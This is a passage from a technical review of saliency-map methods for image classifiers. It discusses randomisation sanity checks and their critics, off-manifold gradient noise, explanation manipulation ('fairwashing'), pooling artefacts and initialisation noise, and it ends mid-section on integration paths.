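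They applied the first test to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and to smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer first and then worked down towards the image, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. They compared maps using the rank correlation between the pixels' scores, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity. One of these was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

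The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, but the guided backpropagation maps did not. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did not change either. Adebayo and colleagues also compare guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one for an X-ray of a hand, taken from a competition to estimate children's bone age. The two maps are almost identical, so a doctor could not have used either to find out what the trained network had learned about bones.

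A viewer can still make out the outline of a junco, a small bird, in its Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network. Measures of visual similarity also stayed high, as did the rank correlation of the absolute scores. But the correlation of the signed scores, which distinguish positive from negative evidence, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

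For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained each network on shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them. The input gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into less connected patches. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. In the Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient maps, some scores changed sign but the digit remained clearly visible. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for those of a properly trained network.

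"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" counts Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, but not every measure supports those verdicts. After the weights of Inception v3 were randomized, its Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as its guided backpropagation maps did. Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which may score as similar on a patch-by-patch measure like SSIM even when their highest values are in different places.

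### Edges and copies of the image

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, without using training data or a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found some of the maps strikingly similar, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A picture of edges often shows the object clearly because it includes the object's outline and markings. Viewers who expect the classifier to use the object may take these edges as confirmation.

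A very small network shows how edges can appear in a gradient without any learning. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up what remains. Each pixel affects nine neighbouring filter positions. A position is active if its result is positive, and a pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to active positions. In a uniform region all nine positions are active or none are, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge only some are active, so the gradient takes a different value and the edge becomes visible, even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues only guess that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

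*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that, for a convolutional network with one layer of random filters, guided backpropagation produces a map that is approximately the input image, whichever class the researcher chooses. The approximation improves as the number of filters grows.

The proof depends on which filters respond to a patch of the image. If the patch is a vector $y$ and a filter is a vector $w$, the filter is active when $w \cdot y > 0$, meaning that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Averaging many random active filters cancels their components perpendicular to $y$ and leaves a vector parallel to $y$. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it adds up the active filters with only positive weights. This roughly recovers the patch at each position, and the patches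 together form the image. The ordinary input gradient adds up the same filters with both positive and negative weights, so they cancel and the result is noise.

This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. For a photograph of a tabby cat, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognisable cat. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each receiving the whole image, produced noise. When the image was reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

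After training, the map copies only part of the image, because many filters respond to edges and other patterns, and patches without them drop out. In VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation removed much of the background once the convolutional layers were trained. Training the final, fully connected layers, which turn patterns into a decision about the class, made almost no difference. In line with this, the maps for two different classes were almost the same. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The input gradient changed greatly, but guided backpropagation still showed the panda.

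These findings qualify the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. Its maps depend on which patterns the convolutional layers have learned to detect, but they show very little about how the network uses those patterns to choose a label, which is what most people want to learn from a saliency map.

### Objections to the tests

The earliest dispute was about whether to compare signed scores or their absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues published a preliminary version of their work as *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), and Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018). According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), the reply was that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if one compares the signed scores. Later experiments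 by Adebayo and colleagues support this, since the signed correlation fell to zero. The remaining difference is in how the scores are used. A program that works with the signed scores can tell a trained network from a random one, but a person looking at a heatmap of absolute values may not be able to.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the sanity checks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to the digit. The two maps will then be alike even if the saliency method is perfectly sensitive to the network. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, whose photographs tend to have a single object in the middle.

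They designed tasks for which the saliency maps of a trained network should differ from those of a random one. In one, they deleted half of the digit from about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. The guided backpropagation maps of whole digits then differed clearly from those of a random network. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on such pairs to about 77 per cent accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both photographs.

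Guided backpropagation can pass the test on a suitable task, but the evidence is mainly example maps, and the result does not hold for every task with two objects. On BlockMNIST, guided backpropagation marked both the digit and the null block. Passing the test is also consistent with partial copying of the image, since training can teach the convolutional layers to stop responding to irrelevant pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to justify preferring the input gradient to guided backpropagation, not that guided backpropagation is a good method.

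Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of evidence. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than the input gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. They then used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure faithfulness, by blurring the 30 regions that each map rated highest and recording how far the class score dropped. On this measure guided backpropagation did substantially better than the other three, as did several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. (Several members of the team helped to invent relevance propagation.)

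One reason for the conflict is that the randomisation test rewards noise. For a patch in map $A$ and the same patch in map $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A program that ignores the network and prints random numbers would therefore appear to be extremely sensitive to the network's weights. The input gradient of a deep network behaves a lot like noise, which could account for some of its success in the test.

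The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map would therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong after passing through random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that weak signals outweigh strong ones. For two groups with the same number of units, one with signals at least ten times as strong as the other, this probability is at most about 3 per cent when the strong group's total is positive.

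Randomising a layer hardly changes the output of some networks. In a ResNet, signals can pass around a layer as well as through it, because the network has skip connections. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map of that network ought to stay nearly the same too, but it would score worse on the test for doing so.

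Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the weights should change the map. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, but their argument about the lower layers applies to networks that are only partly random. A completely random network has no learned layers, so any resemblance between the map and the object must come from the image and the architecture. The maps of the child's hand are an example of such a resemblance.

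Their measure of faithfulness has a weakness too. They acknowledge that a partly blurred photograph is unlike the images the network learned from. The measure might also favour maps that merely find the object, since blurring the object will usually lower the class score. Testing an edge detector on the same measure would show how much of guided backpropagation's advantage comes from merely finding the object.

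Researchers still use the tests in 2026, but with more reservations. Sarpong and Commey list both tests among the checks for a saliency method and call them necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and keeps parameter randomisation as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of the same criticism and reports similarity for a completely random network. But it still compares absolute scores, which Binder and colleagues consider especially misleading.

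The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a vision transformer for medical images, the network's own maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that two maps are proportional. But the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values always have a high cosine similarity, because most of each map is the same even background.

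A result can also be hard to interpret when the measure is reasonable. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies the cascading test to a network that recognises diseases on apple leaves, using 40 images. Randomising the final classifier left a rank correlation with the original map of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the network learned. However, SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 when the randomisation reached earlier layers, and to 0.26 when the whole network was random. If image structure alone had produced the map, the correlation should have stayed high. A better reading is that SmoothGrad depended on patterns learned in the middle of the network and only slightly on the final classifier.

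### A random map that looks structured

The data manifold can be used to build a map that has structure but no connection to the classifier. The tangent space that Bordt and colleagues estimate for handwritten digits has ten directions. Multiplying each direction by a random number and adding the results produces a map that lies entirely within the tangent space, so it gets the highest possible score on any measure of how much of a map lies there. Bordt and colleagues observe that such a map has visible structure, but that this structure is not particularly relevant to the classification.

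This procedure doesn't use the classifier, so Bordt and colleagues say that the map fails the parameter-randomisation test. It clearly does if the ten numbers stay fixed for each image, because the map is then identical for a trained and an untrained network. If the program draws new numbers each time, the two maps will usually differ, and the method could pass because of a low similarity score. Binder and colleagues found the same weakness with noise, but here the maps look meaningful. Computing the map twice for the same trained network would expose the problem, since the two results would differ.

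Structure alone is therefore not enough to make a map an explanation. Bordt and colleagues propose that a map must both depend on the model and lie in the tangent space. The randomisation tests are a minimum check of the first requirement. They also note that the tangent space is a poor guide to importance whenever an image contains irrelevant objects, as in BlockMNIST. The lines in the null block vary from image to image just as the digit does, so a random map from the tangent space would generally mark both blocks, even for a classifier that uses only the digit.

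## Why gradient maps look noisy: sensitivity in directions the data never take

The input gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like speckle. When Smilkov and colleagues computed it for a photograph of a gazelle, the bright pixels only roughly matched the regions a person would pick out. One explanation is that training teaches a classifier to score realistic images but does little to determine its response to unrealistic ones. The gradient measures the response to every tiny change in the image, and most such changes are unrealistic. In this section, perceptual alignment mainly means that a map resembles the object.

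### Two classifiers that agree on all the data

Suppose that an image has only two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2$ is zero in every image that ever occurs. The label is the sign of $x_1$. The data manifold is then the line $x_2 = 0$, and its tangent space contains only changes in $x_1$. Now compare two classifiers:

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$$

Suppose each image has two pixels, where $x_1$ determines the label and $x_2$ is always zero. The classifiers $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$ then agree on the score of every image in the data, but their input gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 5). The gradient map for $g$ is therefore five times as bright on the pixel that never varies as on the pixel that determines the label.

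The fraction in tangent space measures this difference. It is the length of a map's projection into the tangent space, divided by the length of the whole map $E$:

$$\text{fraction in tangent space} = \frac{\lVert \text{proj}_{\mathcal{T}_x} E \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert}$$

The fraction is 1 for $f$ and $1/\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2}$, or 0.196, for $g$. Both classifiers have perfect test accuracy, so that measure cannot be used to tell them apart.

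The gradient of $g$ is correct, since raising $x_2$ by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.5. The map accurately shows how $g$ would respond to a strange image, but it is misleading about how $g$ distinguishes the images it actually receives.

Ordinary training can produce a classifier like $g$. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts each weight of such a classifier in proportion to the pixel value that the weight multiplies. Because $x_2$ is always zero, its weight never changes. If that weight starts at 5, it will still be 5 after training.

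The same thing happens in a small neural network, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and training changes only the weights between the image and that layer. All the data lie in a flat subspace, with $\ell$ of the $d$ possible directions at right angles to it. The weights in those $\ell$ directions keep their random starting values. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active for an image, the part of the gradient at right angles to the data almost certainly has a length of at least

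$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

when $\ell$ is large. With 1,024 pixels, data in ten dimensions and half the units active, this minimum is about 0.5, however many training images there are. Smaller starting weights reduce the unwanted sensitivity. So does L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, including those that the data never affect.

Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so they do not lie in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 90 per cent of the variance lies in 98 directions for CIFAR10 and 86 for MNIST. Training can therefore change the weights in the remaining directions, but the data influence them only weakly. The proof also covers only one trained layer, although the paper's experiments suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly.

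### The same predictions with almost any map

If the data do not fix the gradient in off-manifold directions, someone could choose it deliberately. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 40 per cent of income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times that quantity to the score changes no decision, but the weights on gender, income and taxes become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. Gender now looks irrelevant in the gradient, although it affects decisions as much as before.

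Anders and colleagues extend the argument to curved manifolds. They prove that for any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier with the same outputs everywhere on the data manifold and a gradient close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between gradient and target is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the dimension of the manifold and $D$ is the number of pixel values. The second classifier must have the same slopes as the original along the $d$ tangent directions, but its slopes in all other directions can take any value. For a ten-dimensional manifold of digits with 1,024 pixels, the bound is about 0.01.

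The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't provide a method for finding one. In practice, Anders and colleagues trained a copy of a network to reproduce both the original's outputs and a target map in the shape of the number 42. They used VGG-16 on CIFAR10 and smaller convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The new maps closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single manipulated network produced the "42" in its input gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps.

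A gradient map that shows a "42" for a picture of a frog is plainly suspicious. But the theorem applies equally to a frog-shaped target, and that map would resemble the object and show no sign of manipulation. Someone can therefore make a classifier's gradient map resemble the object without changing how the classifier labels realistic images.

Anders and colleagues then projected the maps onto an estimated tangent space. The "42" mostly disappeared, and the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike again. The projected maps were also less noisy, even for unmanipulated networks. They argue that training leaves the off-manifold components undetermined, so these are "essentially chosen at random". This links the manipulation to ordinary speckle, but it is an interpretation of example maps, not a measurement of where the speckle lies.

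### A sensible classifier can also point off the manifold

A theorem by Bordt and colleagues shows that a low fraction in tangent space can arise without a useless weight. In their dataset, every point lies on a single closed curve that runs along $x_1$ from −½ to ½, then along $x_2$, then back along $x_1$, then along $x_3$, and so on through all the dimensions. The label is the sign of $x_1$, and they leave out points with $x_1$ very close to zero.

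The classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin uses only $x_1$. It makes no errors on test data, and its gradient points along $x_1$ everywhere. Where the curve also runs along $x_1$, the gradient lies in the tangent space and the fraction is 1, but where the curve runs along another coordinate, the gradient is at right angles to it and the fraction is 0. Each case covers just under half of the data. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a high fraction, and the fraction can be low even if no one has tampered with the classifier. Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a two-layer network on such data.

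The classifier $g$ had a low fraction because of an unnecessary weight. Here the gradient marks exactly the coordinate that decides the label, even where the fraction is 0. At those points, a small change in $x_1$ produces an unrealistic example, while a large one leads to the opposite class. So an off-manifold gradient may be hard to interpret and still correctly identify what the classifier uses.

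### Measuring the fraction in images

To measure the fraction for real classifiers, Bordt and colleagues need a tangent space for each image, which they get from an autoencoder in one of two ways. For a set of digits called MNIST32, they draw ten random numbers, use the decoder to turn them into a digit of 32 by 32 pixels, and label it with an auxiliary classifier. Because every image comes from the decoder, they can compute its tangent space exactly. This doesn't work well for photographs, because a decoder with few inputs cannot generate convincing ones. For those, they pass real photographs through the autoencoder and use the somewhat blurry reconstructions as the dataset, with the original labels.

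They then train a classifier on these images and compute its saliency maps. For each image, they compute the tangent directions as the derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to its $k$ inputs. The projection of a saliency map is the combination of these directions closest to the map.

Even a map of random numbers has a fraction above zero. Its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over $d$ directions at right angles to one another, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The tangent space contains $k$ of these directions and so gets a share of $k/d$. The expected fraction is the square root of that share:

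$$\text{random baseline} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

For MNIST32 it is $\sqrt{10/1024}$, or about 0.10. If $k$ equaled $d$, every map would score 1, so the measure would be useless.

Bordt and colleagues used six datasets. One of them, EMNIST128, contains handwritten letters and digits. The dimensions of the other five give these baselines:

| Dataset | Pixel values, $d$ | Tangent dimensions, $k$ | Random baseline |
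|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 (the same digits, enlarged) | 65,536 | 10 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays, for pneumonia | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 |
| Retina photographs, for diabetic eye disease | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 |

The paper gives a baseline of 0.20 for both CIFAR10 and the X-rays. The CIFAR10 figure is off only by rounding, but the X-ray figure is inconsistent with the stated dimensions. The fractions plotted for the X-rays run from about 0.15 to 0.40, so if the dimensions are right, many of the X-ray maps are no better aligned than random numbers. That would contradict the paper's claim that all methods do considerably better than chance on every dataset.

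In the other datasets, the gradient was better aligned than chance but the least aligned of the four methods. Input × Gradient had the highest fractions on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on EMNIST128, the X-rays and the retina photographs. Integrated Gradients also improved on the gradient. Bordt and colleagues write that all three methods improved on it for every dataset, but their discussion of the enlarged digits implies that SmoothGrad did not on MNIST32. When they repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times from the beginning, they got the same ranking nine times, and in the remaining run no method improved on the gradient.

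Enlarging the digits lowered every method's fraction and made SmoothGrad better than the gradient. The ranking therefore depends partly on image size, so it doesn't show which methods are better in general.

On MNIST32, the mean fraction of the map's length that lay in the tangent space was 0.31 for the gradient and 0.40 for Input × Gradient. Adversarial training raised the gradient's fraction to 0.68. Because the lengths of perpendicular components add as squares, a fraction of 0.31 means that only about 10 per cent of the map's squared length lies in the tangent space, and 0.40 means 16 per cent.

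With the same numbers, speckle can dominate a map even when a classifier has learned to respond more strongly to realistic changes. If 10 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies in the ten tangent directions and 90 per cent in the other 1,014, the classifier is on average more than three times as sensitive to a single tangent direction as to a single off-manifold one. But there are about a hundred times as many off-manifold directions, so their combined contribution is larger.

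### A retraining test without the classifier

Bordt and colleagues also relate the tangent space to the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) benchmark, in which researchers remove the pixels that a saliency map rates highest, train a new network on the damaged images and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the map is supposed to have identified the important pixels.

On MNIST32, Input × Gradient did best of the four methods and had the highest fraction in tangent space. But a ranking of pixels based on the tangent space alone did better than all four. To make this ranking, Bordt and colleagues treated each pixel as a map with a single bright point and measured the fraction of that map in tangent space. Pixels where handwriting varies a lot score high, and pixels that are nearly always black score low.

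This ranking does not use the classifier, so its better result does not show that maps closer to the tangent space are more faithful. ROAR, like the retraining test by Shah and colleagues, measures which pixels are informative for a new network.

### What the participants preferred

Bordt and colleagues tested whether people see the difference by asking 30 students, most with no machine learning experience, to compare pairs of pictures. For CIFAR10, the students saw the gradient and Input × Gradient maps of the same photograph and chose the one that better highlighted the object. For MNIST32, they chose the more "structured" picture. They could also answer that the two were similar.

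| Comparison | Decisions | Chose lower fraction | Chose higher fraction | No choice | Mean fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: gradient and Input × Gradient | 300 | 36 | 217 | 47 | 0.27 and 0.43 |
| MNIST32: off-manifold part and tangent part of one map | 600 | 0 | 580 | 20 | 0 and 1 |
| MNIST32: two maps of the same digit | 600 | 143 | 315 | 142 | 0.32 and 0.38 |

The 580-to-0 result was almost certain in advance, because even a random map from the MNIST32 tangent space looks structured. Participants had also just seen scattered dots as an example of an unstructured picture and a letter A as an example of a structured one.

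Comparing two maps of the same digit is a better test because neither map lay entirely inside or outside the tangent space. Participants chose the map with the higher fraction in just over half of the decisions, more than twice as often as they chose the other. The mean fractions, 0.32 and 0.38, correspond to about 10 and 14 per cent of squared length, so people noticed fairly small differences, or something correlated with them.

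On CIFAR10, participants chose Input × Gradient in 72 per cent of decisions. The gradient's fraction in the tangent space was 0.27, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.22. Measured by squared length, about 7 per cent of the gradient lay in the tangent space, compared with 4.7 per cent for random numbers and about 18 per cent for Input × Gradient. Participants evidently didn't need most of a map to lie in the tangent space to prefer it, since about four-fifths of the map they preferred lay outside.

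The reported significance (p < 0.01 in all three comparisons) was calculated as if the decisions were a large sample, but all 300 decisions on CIFAR10 came from 30 people looking at a pool of 15 photographs. The preference within that pool is too strong to dismiss as chance, although 15 tiny photographs are weak evidence for a claim about photographs in general.

In a shorter version for a 2023 workshop, Bordt and colleagues report the same counts of choices and the same MNIST32 means, but leave out the total numbers of decisions and the mean fractions for the maps in the study. The participants judged which digit maps were more structured, but this version says they judged which were more "perceptually-aligned". The two differ because a map can have plenty of structure without resembling the digit.

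### How much is due to multiplication by the image

Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the image, which can copy the picture into the map whatever the classifier has learned. This can also raise the fraction in tangent space. Suppose the strokes of MNIST32 digits only ever touch 200 of the 1,024 pixels and black has the value zero. A map of random numbers has an expected fraction of 0.10. Setting the other 824 pixels to zero removes most of the map's length but none of its tangent part, because realistic changes never touch those pixels. The expected fraction rises to $\sqrt{10/200}$, or 0.22, even though the map contains no information from any classifier.

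Multiplying the map by the photograph probably affects the fraction less for CIFAR10, because the photographs fill the frame and leave no blank border to erase. The effect could still be large enough to matter, because the product keeps the photograph's light and dark areas. In the earlier experiment with ImageNet photographs and random vectors, the photograph dominated the result. A student asked which map better highlights a horse may therefore choose the one that contains more of the horse.

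The CIFAR10 comparison can't separate the effect of multiplying by the photograph from a real improvement in the map. A third map, made by multiplying the photograph by random numbers, would have separated them. If its fraction were also near 0.43 and students liked it as much as Input × Gradient, the multiplication would explain the whole result. The comparison of two maps of the same digit has the same weakness, because two of the four methods multiply by the image.

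However, the manifold account does not depend on this artefact. SmoothGrad does not multiply by the image, and it had the highest fractions on three datasets. The tangent space also helps explain why an unmultiplied gradient looks like static. It remains uncertain how much of the students' preference comes from the fraction itself.

### Depth, ReLU units and pooling

The data leave the off-manifold part of the gradient largely unconstrained, and its values may depend on the network's depth. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients at neighbouring inputs become less correlated as standard feedforward networks get deeper. At 50 layers, the gradients are indistinguishable from white noise, in which every value is independent of the one before. ResNets of the same depth keep some of the correlation.

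This finding concerns how the gradient changes from one input to the next. It explains why two copies of a photograph that look identical can have different maps, and why averaging the maps of noisy copies helps. It doesn't by itself explain why neighbouring pixels within one map differ so much.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) attributes the noise to irrelevant features that pass through ReLU units. If a patch of background activates a unit even weakly, the unit passes the gradient back to that patch at full strength. The paper's remedy, Rectified Gradient, applies a threshold at each layer as the gradient passes back towards the image. This produces cleaner maps, but a threshold would remove weak signals whether or not the network used them, so cleaner maps do not prove that irrelevant features cause the noise.

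Pooling is a more mechanical cause. Convolutional networks shrink their grids of features between layers, often by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. When the gradient travels back through a block of two by two values, all of it goes to the one value that was the largest:

$$\text{max-pooling:}\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{average-pooling:}\ \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

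Max-pooling produces a speckled or chequered gradient pattern over a whole grid, while average-pooling spreads the gradient smoothly. Striding, which means moving a filter two or more pixels at a time, can also produce an uneven pattern because the filter may cover some pixels more often than others.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced these patterns through a ResNet-50 by measuring what share of the gradient consisted of high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. This share jumped at the max-pooling operations, even in an untrained network, so the network cannot have learned the pattern from data. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling greatly reduced the share, and VGG-16 gave similar results.

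They also tested whether the gradient's fine detail matters. The gradient predicts how much a small change to an image will change the classifier's output. Removing the gradient's high frequencies made these predictions only slightly less accurate, and they were still better than predictions from a shuffled gradient or random noise. This suggests that much of the speckle has little to do with the output, but the result depends on which changes are tested, because changes without fine detail can't reveal even a strong sensitivity to it.

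This is consistent with the manifold account. A faint chequerboard is not a realistic change to a photograph, so the pattern from max-pooling would lie almost entirely outside the tangent space. Pooling helps shape the off-manifold part of the gradient, and training on the data would do little to remove it.

### Noise from the random start

The weights of $g$ suggest that if the off-manifold part of the gradient depends on random starting weights, networks with different starting weights should have different speckle. To test how much maps vary in this way, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in their 2023 conference paper *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each network on the same images. They varied only the starting weights and the other random choices of training, such as the order of the images. The 30 copies of ResNet-18 had almost the same accuracy,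 between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

For each photograph, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of $\sigma$. A value below 1 means that the differences between copies are larger than what they have in common. These are the averages for Imagenette:

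| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

A ratio of 0.589 means that only about a quarter of the squared length of a single network's gradient map is common to all the copies, and the rest is specific to that network. For some photographs, the maps differed in more than speckle. For one picture of a golf ball, a single network's map highlighted areas that hardly overlapped with those in the average map.

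Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients, and the ratio was no higher than for Integrated Gradients alone. Averaging over noisy copies of an image makes one network's map look cleaner, but it does not remove the differences between networks. A smooth map may therefore look trustworthy but still be largely specific to one training run.

To find out what affects the ratio, they trained simple convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, 20 for each design. Wider layers raised the ratio, and additional layers lowered it. Adding ReLU units or max-pooling caused the largest drop. A VGG-19 with a smooth alternative to ReLU gave similar results, so the function's sharp corner is not essential. When all copies of a ResNet-18 began with the same weights, the ratio rose only from 0.694 to 0.830, so a good deal of the variation comes from other random choices in training.

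Averaging the maps of 30 separately trained networks raises the ratio about 5.5 times, in line with the square root of 30. The average often looks much more like the object. Averaging is a good way to learn which parts of the photographs predict the label, and Woerl and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. But the average is a worse explanation of any one classifier, because it discards whatever distinguishes that classifier from the rest.

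The experiment fits the idea that data leave part of the gradient undetermined, but it does not show that the variable part is off-manifold, because Woerl and colleagues did not project their maps into a tangent space. They think some of the variation arises because networks rely on different features of the same object, such as different parts of a dog. Those would be real differences in what the classifiers use, and they might lie within the tangent space.

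### Patterns that people cannot see

Speckle might also accurately reflect patterns the classifier uses, such as fine textures and faint regularities in photographs that people overlook. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or only reflects the limits of the method.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent case that grainy gradients reflect a real feature of the network, its reliance on high-frequency information. The paper supports this with a theorem for data in which neighbouring pixels are similar, and with experiments on networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU function bends at zero. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10 and Imagenette, a sharper bend produced finer grain in the input gradient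 on average. If the grain comes from the network's own function, methods such as SmoothGrad explain a smoother substitute for the network, and the paper measures the resulting gap.

However, fine grain in the gradient can exaggerate a feature that hardly affects the output. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah et al., 2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. For example, the function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. A map based on that slope would be correct about tiny changes to the input but almost useless for judging what determines the output. Mehrpanah and colleagues make a good case that the grain is a property of the network, but this doesn't mean that the network's decisions depend on it.

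Melamed and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a small change at right angles to the data can reverse the network's label, and that the same change works for many images. Someone who wants to know how an attacker might fool the classifier needs the off-manifold part of the gradient, which projecting the map into the tangent space would remove.

The experiments on MNIST32 help to separate sensitivity in directions the data never take from the use of invisible patterns. The decoder generated every image in that dataset, so the images contain no texture that it cannot produce. Hidden texture therefore cannot explain why about 90 per cent of the squared length of the network's gradient still lay outside the tangent space. It might explain a similar result for a network trained on ordinary photographs, because if an autoencoder blurs away a useful texture, sensitivity to that texture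 will be wrongly counted as off-manifold.

Researchers could test this by removing the suspected pattern from real photographs and measuring how well the existing network still recognises them. If $x_2$ is always zero, removing it changes nothing, however large its weight. If accuracy falls, the network was probably using the pattern, although accuracy might also fall because the filtered images are unlike those the network was trained on. Bordt and colleagues require an explanation to lie in the tangent space. This is reasonable when it excludes the weight on $x_2$, but not when it excludes a texture that appears in the photographs and helps the network classify them.

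## Unrealistic inputs along integration paths and under masks

Some saliency methods run the classifier on images unlike any it was trained on. Integrated Gradients uses blends of a baseline image and the photograph, and masking methods use the photograph with parts blanked out. Training does little to determine how the classifier responds to such images, so its responses may add noise to the map. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep these images realistic. When they claim better perceptual alignment, they usually mean that the maps look less speckled and concentrate on the object.

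### A short cut through the circle

Suppose an image has two pixel values and all realistic images lie on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line between the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ from the centre, so it lies 0.29 inside the circle. The path along the circle is longer (1.57 instead of 1.41), but every image on it is realistic.

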